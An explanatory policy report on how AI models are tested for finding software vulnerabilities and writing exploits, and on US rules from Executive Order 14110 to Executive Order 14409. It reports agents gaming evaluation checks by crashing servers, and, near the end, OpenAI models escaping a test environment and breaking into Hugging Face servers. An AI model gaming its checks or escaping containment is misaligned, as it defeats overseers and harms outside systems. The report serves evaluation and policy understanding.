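# Testing AI models for finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits: what policy requires and how the tests work

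## Vulnerabilities, exploits and what it means to test a model for them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. AI models can now find vulnerabilities and write exploits, and AI companies, government institutes and university groups test how well new models do both. The United States ordered developers to report the results of such tests in 2023, and several later rules also call for them. Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where people did this work by hand for decades before models could.

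### Finding and fixing flaws

Many vulnerabilities are coding mistakes. Others come from configuration choices, design decisions or unexpected interactions between systems, according to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of reported flaws. The harm can range from a leak of private data to physical injury. Security researchers look for flaws by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program vast numbers of random or half-random inputs and watching for one that makes it misbehave. Ordinary users also come across flaws by chance, and several definitions in NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, cover weaknesses triggered by accident.

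Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Someone must correct the code, and the correction (a patch) must reach the affected machines, as Householder points out in the preface to CERT/CC's guide to vulnerability disclosure. Until the patch arrives, publicity mostly helps attackers, so finders usually tell the software's maker privately first, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure.

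*Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* describes how CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, handles disclosure. CISA collects a report, checks that it is not a duplicate, and works with the maker to analyse the flaw and develop a patch. Where possible, it gives users time to install the patch before publishing. If the maker does not respond, CISA may publish as early as 45 days after it first tried to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists. Many makers still have no procedure for receiving such reports. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and foreign partners issued joint advice on setting one up, which WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026) summarises for water utilities.

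A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about or have not yet fixed. An n-day is publicly known and already has a fix, which many users may not have installed. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's threat intelligence group, uses a slightly narrower definition of zero-day that includes only flaws attackers exploited before a patch was public. It lists 90 in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These figures cover only detected attacks, so they leave out flaws that nobody has found and flaws that researchers reported before anyone exploited them.

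Zero-days are valuable because no patch is available for them. A 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, puts the price of an exploit for a browser zero-day at a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. It also cites a finding by RAND, an American policy institute, that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery.

N-days take less work to exploit because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. Users then have to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

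### From a flaw to an attack

A hypothetical chain of print shops uses a small program to open the pictures that customers upload for printing. The program has a flaw that nobody knows about in how it handles one rare type of picture file.

A researcher reading the code notices the careless passage and suspects a vulnerability. Many such suspicions turn out to be wrong, often because another part of the program rejects the odd files before they can do any damage.

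To check, the researcher makes a picture of the rare kind and uploads it to a copy of the program, which crashes. That picture is a triggering input, which shows that the flaw is real but does not yet give anyone control of the program. An attacker with only this input could force the shop to keep restarting its program, but could not read customers' photographs.

Taking control of the program requires a different picture, one that makes the program carry out the sender's instructions instead of crashing. Mitigations are protections built into software or an operating system that make flaws harder to exploit. One common mitigation randomizes where a program keeps its data in memory, so that an attacker cannot know the locations in advance. Another, the sandbox, isolates a program from the rest of the machine.

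Attackers tend to get past such protections in stages. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as a progression from a small initial flaw, through stronger powers such as reading and altering memory at will, to a concrete result such as running code without permission. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this progression into 16 capabilities that a computer can check one by one. They range from getting the program to run the flawed code to making it run any code the attacker likes.

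Suppose the attacker now controls the computer in one shop. The payment records for every shop in the chain are on a server at head office, so the attacker has to explore the network, find passwords or further flaws, and move from machine to machine without anyone noticing. This work has little in common with the earlier work on the program's code. Evaluators test it in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where they can safely try attacks with many steps.

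The stages are sometimes closer together. Some flaws let an outsider insert commands directly into a program, and Charrier and colleagues note that in business software these flaws often give reliable control without intricate work on memory. Memory-handling errors made up only about 35 percent of the zero-days they tracked for 2025. An intruder with a stolen password may not need a software flaw at all.

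### Why finding and exploiting need separate tests

Someone can be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them. Finding them largely means reading a lot of code and looking for what its author overlooked. Exploiting a memory flaw has been hard for human specialists for decades. Wang and colleagues explain that it requires exact reasoning about what a program does while it runs, where its data is at each moment, and how to combine several partial gains despite the mitigations.

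Lee and Brumley criticize earlier tests for treating a crash as success and so skipping the harder step of taking control of the program. In their own tests in May 2026, the eight publicly available models reached the flawed code almost every time and often crashed the program, but only one took control, and only on one of the 41 flaws. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not then public, ran code of its own choosing on 18 of the 41. A test that stopped at the crash would have missed most of this difference.

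The opposite mistake is also possible. Exploitation tests usually identify the flaw for the model at the start. Wang and colleagues give the model a triggering input and a description, and Lee and Brumley give it the patch. A high score on either test is evidence that the model can exploit a flaw somebody has pointed out, but not that it would have found the flaw unaided.

Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are dual-use skills, meaning they can be used for protection or for harm. A defender can use a working exploit to judge how serious a flaw is, decide which patch to install first and check whether a mitigation works. A model that can write exploits also lowers the expertise an attacker needs.

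### What happens in a test run

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. To work on software, it needs a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. A model working in steps like this, with tools such as a command line, is called an agent.

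Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, explains that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. Lee and Brumley saw that the harness can change the result. They ran models first in the same plain harness and then in the command-line products from the models' own developers. On one flaw, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got one step further in OpenAI's product than in the plain harness.

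The print-shop program could serve as a task, which is a single test with fixed inputs and a fixed standard of success. Following Wang and colleagues, the evaluators would put a copy of the program in an isolated environment and choose which mitigations to switch on. They would give the agent the source code, a picture that crashes the program and a short description of the flaw, but by default would hold back the patch. They would also hide a freshly generated string of characters where only someone in control of the machine could reach it.

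The agent then has two hours. It can study the code, build pictures, send them to the running copy and reset that copy when it breaks. A program checks whether the string the agent submits is correct. Security specialists have long used puzzles like this, called capture-the-flag tasks, in competitions. They are useful for testing agents because an agent cannot pass merely by claiming success.

The string alone does not show how the agent got it, since the agent might have used an easier flaw elsewhere in the program. So a second AI model reads the transcript, the complete record of the attempt, and judges whether the agent used the intended flaw. Lee and Brumley distrust AI judges for this purpose and rely on mechanical checks. To confirm a crash, for example, they run the agent's input on an untouched copy of the flawed program and on a repaired copy, and count the crash only if the flawed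 copy crashes and the repaired one exits normally.

A loose check can pass an agent that hasn't done the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the centre's old transcripts for cheating. On one internal test built from publicly known flaws, at least 4.8 percent of the logged attempts had passed because the agent overloaded and crashed the server. In the print shop example, this would be like giving an agent full marks for crashing the program when the task was to take it over.

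Evaluators must also decide when to stop an attempt. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. They reject a time limit because some companies serve their models faster than others. Under the two-hour limit in *ExploitGym*, some models got through about eight times as many turns as others. Counting turns makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves speed and price out of the score, and a real attacker would care about both. Lee and Brumley record them separately.

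The same model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat each task. The number they report depends on how they combine the attempts. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75 percent of attempts will succeed in all three of three attempts about 42 percent of the time (0.75³). Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98 percent (1 − 0.25³). The 42 percent figure is more useful to a company that wants a dependable assistant, while the 98 percent figure better reflects the chances of an attacker who can try again unnoticed.

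A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a common scoring method. Benchmarks are popular largely because they are cheap to repeat and easy to compare. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, recommends them particularly where evaluators are short of time, expertise or money, but says they cannot serve every purpose.

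### Two meanings of red-teaming

The tests described so far measure a model's capabilities against other software, such as whether it can break into the print-shop program. Evaluators also look for weaknesses in the model itself by testing its safeguards, the measures that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. For example, they test whether a stranger could persuade the model to help with the break-in after its developer has trained it to refuse. People call both kinds of test "red-teaming".

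*What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the popularity of the term "red-teaming" in the United States to Cold War military simulations in which a red team played the enemy. Cybersecurity firms adopted it for staged break-ins at a client's offices or network. AI developers then borrowed it from them, and many came to use it for coaxing a chatbot into saying what it should not. In August 2023, thousands of people did this to eight language models at a hacker conference event that the White House co-hosted.

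The 2023 US executive order's definition of AI red-teaming, quoted in the blog essay *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, begins "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Read literally, it does not cover testing whether an AI system can find flaws in other software, such as a browser.

Specialists do not always distinguish between testing an AI system for weaknesses and testing what it can do. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), which draws on a workshop with people from government, companies and universities, reports that testers often use "red-teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance in a test, which is nearly the opposite of trying to make it fail. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), people who red-team AI systems and those who red-team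 computer networks work mostly apart, with separate conferences and literature. Some official documents do keep the two kinds of test separate. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, lists adversarial probing of an AI system's weaknesses and tests of what agents can accomplish under separate headings.

A model may refuse every request to attack the print shop and still be able to do it, so evaluators who want to know the limits of a model's ability often switch its safeguards off, as Wang and colleagues did with the developers' permission. Tests of the safeguards leave them on, and CSET suggests also testing an unguarded version of the same model to show how much the safeguards contribute.

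## Why the United States made this a reporting category in 2023

The difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards allow mattered in the American rule of 2023. President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and most of the text in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) consists of instructions for agencies to write guidance, run pilot projects or recruit staff. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying primarily to government. But one passage affected AI companies by directing the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of very powerful models to report certain information, including results of tests on finding vulnerabilities and writing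 exploits.

### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) of the order defines the models of concern, "dual-use foundation models", as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels). Such a model has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is useful in a wide range of contexts. It also performs very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

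One example of such a task is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many different potential targets. The other two are helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and escaping human control by deception.

The cyber example joins discovery and exploitation with "and", so it does not cover a model that could find the flaw in the print shop's picture program but could not turn it into an attack. Such a model might still qualify through some other serious risk, because the three tasks are only examples. A model built solely for hacking, with a few billion parameters, would be too small to meet the definition however good it was.

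A developer could not avoid the definition by adding safeguards, because section 3(k) includes models provided to users with technical protections against misuse. The section does not explain why, but section 4.6 lists the removal of safeguards among the risks of models whose weights (the same internal numbers) anyone can download. A test in which the model merely refused to help would therefore be poor evidence that it fell outside the definition.

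### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) of the order gave Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing potential dual-use foundation models or had shown an intent to develop them. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to report red-team test results and the steps they took in response.

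The drafters planned the test reports in two stages. NIST, the standards agency, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, after which companies would report how their models did in tests based on those guidelines. Until then, companies owed the government "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
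- "the discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of associated exploits"
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that a model could replicate or spread itself.

The word "any" meant that a company that had never tested whether its model could write exploits had no result to report, and the clause did not require it to run a test. The clause also set no minimum quality for tests, so a weak one was enough. No score barred a model from release, and companies did not have to wait for the government's opinion. But they were legally required to disclose what they had found, even if the tests had gone badly.

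In a post for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra describe the duty as premarket reporting, but the clause requires reports "on an ongoing basis" and mentions no release date. They also read the order's broad idea of red-teaming as an umbrella term for many kinds of test, and warn agencies not to treat those tests as interchangeable.

The drafters evidently meant the cyber item to cover a model's own skill at hacking, though a hurried reader could take it to mean bugs in the developer's product. The order's definition of red-teaming, quoted earlier, opens narrowly, but its second sentence extends to "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system", which include a model's ability to attack other software. The reporting clause then names vulnerabilities and exploits in a list of things a model might do or help someone do.

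### The July 2023 commitments

Three months earlier, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made voluntary promises that covered much of the same ground. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming for every major public release of such models, with significant attention to how a system could aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use".

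The subjects in the commitments overlap with those in the order, but the lists are not the same.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | Order's definition of the models | Order's interim test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical, radiological | Biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear | Biological only |
| Vulnerabilities and exploits | Yes | Yes, if automated and usable against many targets | Yes |
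| Acting through software or tools | Yes, including control of physical systems | Not named | Yes |
| Self-replication | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Escaping human control by deception | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Not named | Not named |

Only biological weapons and the pairing of vulnerabilities with exploits appear in all three columns. By the summer of 2023, officials had evidently settled on hacking as a core concern but were still adding and removing other subjects.

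The order legally required developers to report test results but did not require them to test. Companies that signed the White House commitments had promised to test, though they faced no legal penalty for breaking that promise. Together, the two documents came close to making testing mandatory for a signatory that kept its word. A developer that had signed nothing could meet the order's test-reporting duty by reporting that it had run no tests. Signatories also promised to publish their safety evaluations, except for dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. The order's clause required reports to the government but did not require publication.

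### What models could do at the time

In 2023 there was little evidence that general-purpose language models could hack well. OpenAI hired outside security experts to test GPT-4 before its release. According to the model's system card, a safety document published in March 2023, GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough to fit in its input, but it did poorly at building exploits for them.

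Systems built for the purpose gave better evidence that machines could do this work. In 2016 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which seven computer systems found, exploited and repaired flaws in specially written software without human help. Those systems relied on program analysis and fuzzing, and could not hold a conversation or plan an attack on an unfamiliar company.

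So the drafters were writing mostly for models that did not exist yet. Other parts of the order fit that reading. The definition includes models that would need modification to become dangerous, and section 4.1(b) required the Department of Energy to build evaluation tools for "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems could do. The worry about exploits was a forecast in 2023, and it looks well founded given Claude Mythos Preview's results in 2026.

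### The reasons the order gives, and the ones readers supplied

The drafters never explain why they singled out vulnerabilities and exploits. The reasons they do give are broader and belong to other provisions. The order's policy section lists cybersecurity among AI's "most pressing security risks", along with biotechnology and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies.

The duty to report test results rested on the Defense Production Act. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to give presidents power over industry for national defence. The act also lets the government collect information from companies. Section 4.2(a) of the 2023 executive order invokes it to ensure a continuous supply of safe, reliable and effective AI, including for defence and for protecting critical infrastructure. Republican lawmakers and free-market groups objected that Congress had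 never meant the act to be used to require regular reports on software safety.

The emergency over malicious cyber activity, declared in 2015, supports a different duty. In section 4.2(c), Biden told Commerce to propose rules requiring American companies that rent out computing power to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets presidents restrict foreign transactions during an emergency. Both provisions concern hacking and large models, but the emergency was not the stated ground for making developers report their tests.

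*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on how regulators choose which models to scrutinize, offers a more specific reason. It uses automated hacking as its example of a dual-use capability that makes stronger models riskier. The words "automated" and "wide range" in the order also suggest a concern with scale, which is a plausible inference. A human team can attack only so many targets at once, while a developer, or someone who has stolen the model, can run many copies of it.

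### The same ability, ordered for defence

Section 4.3(b) of the order required the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security each to complete a pilot project within 180 days. The projects had to use AI, such as large language models, to help find and fix vulnerabilities in critical government software, systems and networks. Defense was responsible for national security systems and Homeland Security for the rest. Within 270 days, each department had to report to the White House on the vulnerabilities it had found and fixed and on what it had learned about using AI to do this.

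The definition of a dangerous model refers to discovering and exploiting flaws, while the instruction to the two departments refers to discovery and "remediation", or repair. The drafters therefore treated finding flaws as useful or harmful depending on what was done with them. CISA, which ran the Homeland Security pilot, concluded in July 2024 that the AI tools it had tried worked best as a supplement to existing tools.

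### From interim duty to revocation

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers of the most powerful systems. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule that would have made companies report every quarter if they had trained, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau would then have sent them questions, including some about red-team results. It estimated that the rule would affect no more than 15 companies. The proposal never became a final rule.

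NIST's guidance also stayed in draft while the order lasted, so the interim wording about "any" tests arguably applied throughout. NIST's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1) in July 2024. The document gave voluntary advice on anticipating how people might misuse a model, measuring that risk before release and responding to misuse afterwards. A second draft in January 2025 added an appendix on cyber misuse.

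Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 called for the government to do some of the testing itself. It told the AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release, including tests of whether they could help with offensive cyber operations. It also told the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service, to develop a way to run fast classified tests of models' cyber abilities. This filled part of the gap in the order, because government testers would no longer depend on whatever a company had chosen to try, although they would still need the company's consent.

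Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's. Three days later he signed another, in which he called existing AI policies barriers to American innovation and had officials review everything done under Executive Order 14110. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months, and AGORA now labels Executive Order 14110 defunct.

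### The 10²⁶ threshold

The order defined dangerous models by what they could do, but a company had to know whether it owed a report before anyone had measured those abilities. Until Commerce set better conditions, Section 4.2(b) therefore applied the duty to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations (individual calculations on whole numbers or decimals). The order also covered computing clusters with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

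The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but had no equivalent for models trained mainly on computer code. A specialised biology model could therefore come under the order with a thousandth of the computation that a specialised hacking model would need, even though the same reporting clause covered both subjects.

*Training Compute Thresholds* defends computation as a first filter because it can be measured early, outsiders can verify it, and it tends to rise with capability. The paper also accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy for risk, and argues that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a model needs.

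The threshold of 10²⁶ operations was high for its time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, puts GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. It estimates that the first models to pass 10²⁶ came out in early 2025, after the revocation. If so, the interim duty may never have covered test results for a publicly released model. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's announcement of January 2024, unless companies were reporting on models still in training or only planned.

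More models were expected to cross the threshold as computing grew. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) examines two later rules with similar thresholds: the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ operations, and the US AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from Biden's last days in office, which used 10²⁶. It forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Forecasts like this suggest that a fixed threshold will eventually cover too many models, including ones that have fallen well behind the best.

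The order's compute threshold can also miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. The company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Under the order's interim terms, Anthropic would not have had to report test results for most of its 2026 releases.

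Anthropic said only "most," so its statement does not establish whether its best hacking models were above or below the old threshold. One commenter replying to backslashN guesses that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations and that several of the smaller Opus models used less. If he is right, the threshold would still have covered the models of greatest concern, though perhaps not for long. He also guesses that training methods new in 2026 could produce a model as good as an earlier Fable with about a third of the computation, or roughly 10²⁶ operations.

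Other developers are well over the 2023 threshold. Our World in Data, a publisher of research statistics, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute in Epoch's database, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. A rule based on the 2023 threshold would cover OpenAI's model and miss much of Anthropic's range, although both companies work at the frontier. It would partly sort developers by how efficiently they use compute in training. Outside estimates would not be a reliable way to enforce it either, because about half of the notable models in the database have no figure, including many recent leading models, and Kaplan writes that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high.

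Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, might not work much better here. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on it. Kaplan thinks it is useful for research but points out that it does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve problems, among other things. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ widely in their ability to write an exploit.

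The 2023 order required Commerce to update the threshold regularly, but Commerce's 2024 proposal kept it at 10²⁶ operations for models. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, instead selects models by their cyber capabilities.

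## What governments require or request now

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, lets developers give officials a model to examine before release. The 2023 order required companies to report tests they had run themselves. The new order also changes which models are covered, selecting them by cyber capability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside its definition.

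### How Executive Order 14409 works

Section 3 gave officials 60 days to design a review. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department only consults, through NIST, which houses CAISI.

The lead agencies had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no score and lists no tasks, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benchmark measures finding flaws, exploiting them or moving through a network. A threshold set at reaching the flawed code would have covered all eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested, while one set at full control would have covered only one of the eight, plus Claude Mythos Preview.

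The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director (the president's adviser on cyber policy), the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Biden's October 2024 memorandum had already asked the NSA for classified tests.

Selecting models by capability covers efficient developers that a computation threshold would miss. However, a company cannot calculate where its model will fall against a secret score, whereas it can calculate its computation before training starts. The order therefore calls for a voluntary framework whose first step lets developers ask the government, while a model is still in development, whether it is covered.

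If it is, section 3(b) lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before selected "trusted partners" get the model, which may be well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the administration dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, and Trump signed the shorter version two weeks later.

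The developer and the government then jointly choose the trusted partners, which are organizations that receive a covered model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Section 3 does not specify which tests officials should run during the 30 days, or what result would count as bad. It creates no duty to report and gives officials no power to delay a release. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws, including export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

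### The vulnerability clearinghouse

When several companies use capable models to scan the same popular software, they are likely to find many of the same flaws and overwhelm its maintainers with duplicate reports. Section 2(d) of the order told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for flaws that models find, with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real, decide which to repair first and help distribute the patches. CISA's disclosure programme already does some of this, but only after somebody sends in a report.

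The White House announced the clearinghouse, named GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July 2026 and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. The White House did not name the participating companies. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said they included developers of open-source AI models but did not specify which, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

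Companies may hesitate to share information about flaws if doing so could get them sued. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them, but when GOLD EAGLE began, that protection was due to lapse on 30 September unless Congress extended it. A senior official conceded at the launch that without an extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy, a non-partisan American nonprofit, quotes the remark in its *Complaint* (2026), which opened its lawsuit over the secrecy of both GOLD EAGLE and the model review.

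### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many observers had expected to read. An official told Axios that even if things were unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

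On 4 August, White House staff went through the text with a larger group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. These companies agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at that meeting. They told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes sense for a cyber test because later training can change how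 well a model writes exploits.

If this account is right, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It covers "national security risks", which is broader than cyber capability, and it exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, while the order does not. Under this framework, an open model with the same hacking skill as a covered one would reach attackers without a government review. The developer cannot recall an open model after release, and users can strip out its safeguards.

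Protect Democracy filed Freedom of Information Act requests for the framework with four agencies on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In mid-September the White House science office released 132 pages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus posted some of them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) and found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest.

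In a second response, on 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document of 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", and another is a draft executive order from May. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the choice.

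The framework was still secret when Bot Mutiny published its account on 6 November, and there is no report of a release since.

### Arguments over the secrecy

In the October letter, the government cites exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act to justify withholding the framework. It argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security. It also claims protection for presidential communications, legal advice, and information covered by the 2015 information-sharing law. It says the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted.

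There are also practical reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks and make it look stronger than it is, or hold its score just below a published threshold to avoid review. A foreign intelligence service could learn which kinds of attack most worry the NSA. A list of trusted partners might also help attackers by showing which banks and utilities had not received early help.

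These reasons justify hiding test questions much better than they justify hiding procedures. Protect Democracy makes the same distinction in its complaint. It asks for the framework's text, the names of participating companies, the terms on which they take part, and the criteria for giving or refusing access, but not for the classified benchmark or threshold. The group argues that without this information, Congress cannot oversee the programme, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and a company left out cannot learn why. The print-shop chain, for example, could not find out whether it could ever qualify as a trusted partner.

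The government has also changed its position. In August, the official's remark about unclassified things implied that the framework was unclassified, but in October the government withheld it under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document in between, or they may believe part of it would reveal the benchmark. The public description of the letter isn't enough to tell which, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemption claim.

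Another objection concerns who checks the NSA. The order's line "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so it might refer only to the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as having the director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Liu argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the relevant expertise to catch mistakes. A flawed benchmark could miss a dangerous model for months without anyone outside knowing.

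Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, as assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and cyber expertise, and they take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would help catch technical errors and limit developers' influence, but it would do less to ensure independence from the government, because the centres work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

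Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which officials keep the detailed tests classified but publish a rough screen, based on computation or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. This seems workable, though a screen based on computation would again risk missing capable models that need little computation.

Secrecy also affects competition, because the biggest companies have read rules that most of their smaller rivals have not. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wants the text published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The AI Now Institute says in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the leaked parts of the rules do not seem to address many of the main concerns about AI safety.

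The question became more pressing in July, when OpenAI models undergoing internal tests escaped their test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed accounts within about six weeks. Protect Democracy points out that outside evaluators still cannot find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still secret by 10 September, while concern about threats was mounting.

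### How voluntary the review is

Under the order's terms, a developer that declines to take part loses nothing. The order cites no statute that could make review compulsory, and Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that courts would quickly block any attempt to require permits without such a statute.

The government has also used export controls to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used export-control authority this way before. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to partners that government agencies had approved. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

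Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the two episodes together amount to licensing in practice. In its view, OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is left-leaning and often criticises Trump, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

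The timing suggests that the directive was not simply punishment for refusing the framework, which did not exist until the end of July. But the directive shows what the government can do when it dislikes a release, and that alone gives companies a reason to cooperate. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly argues that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage may make participation nearly mandatory in practice.

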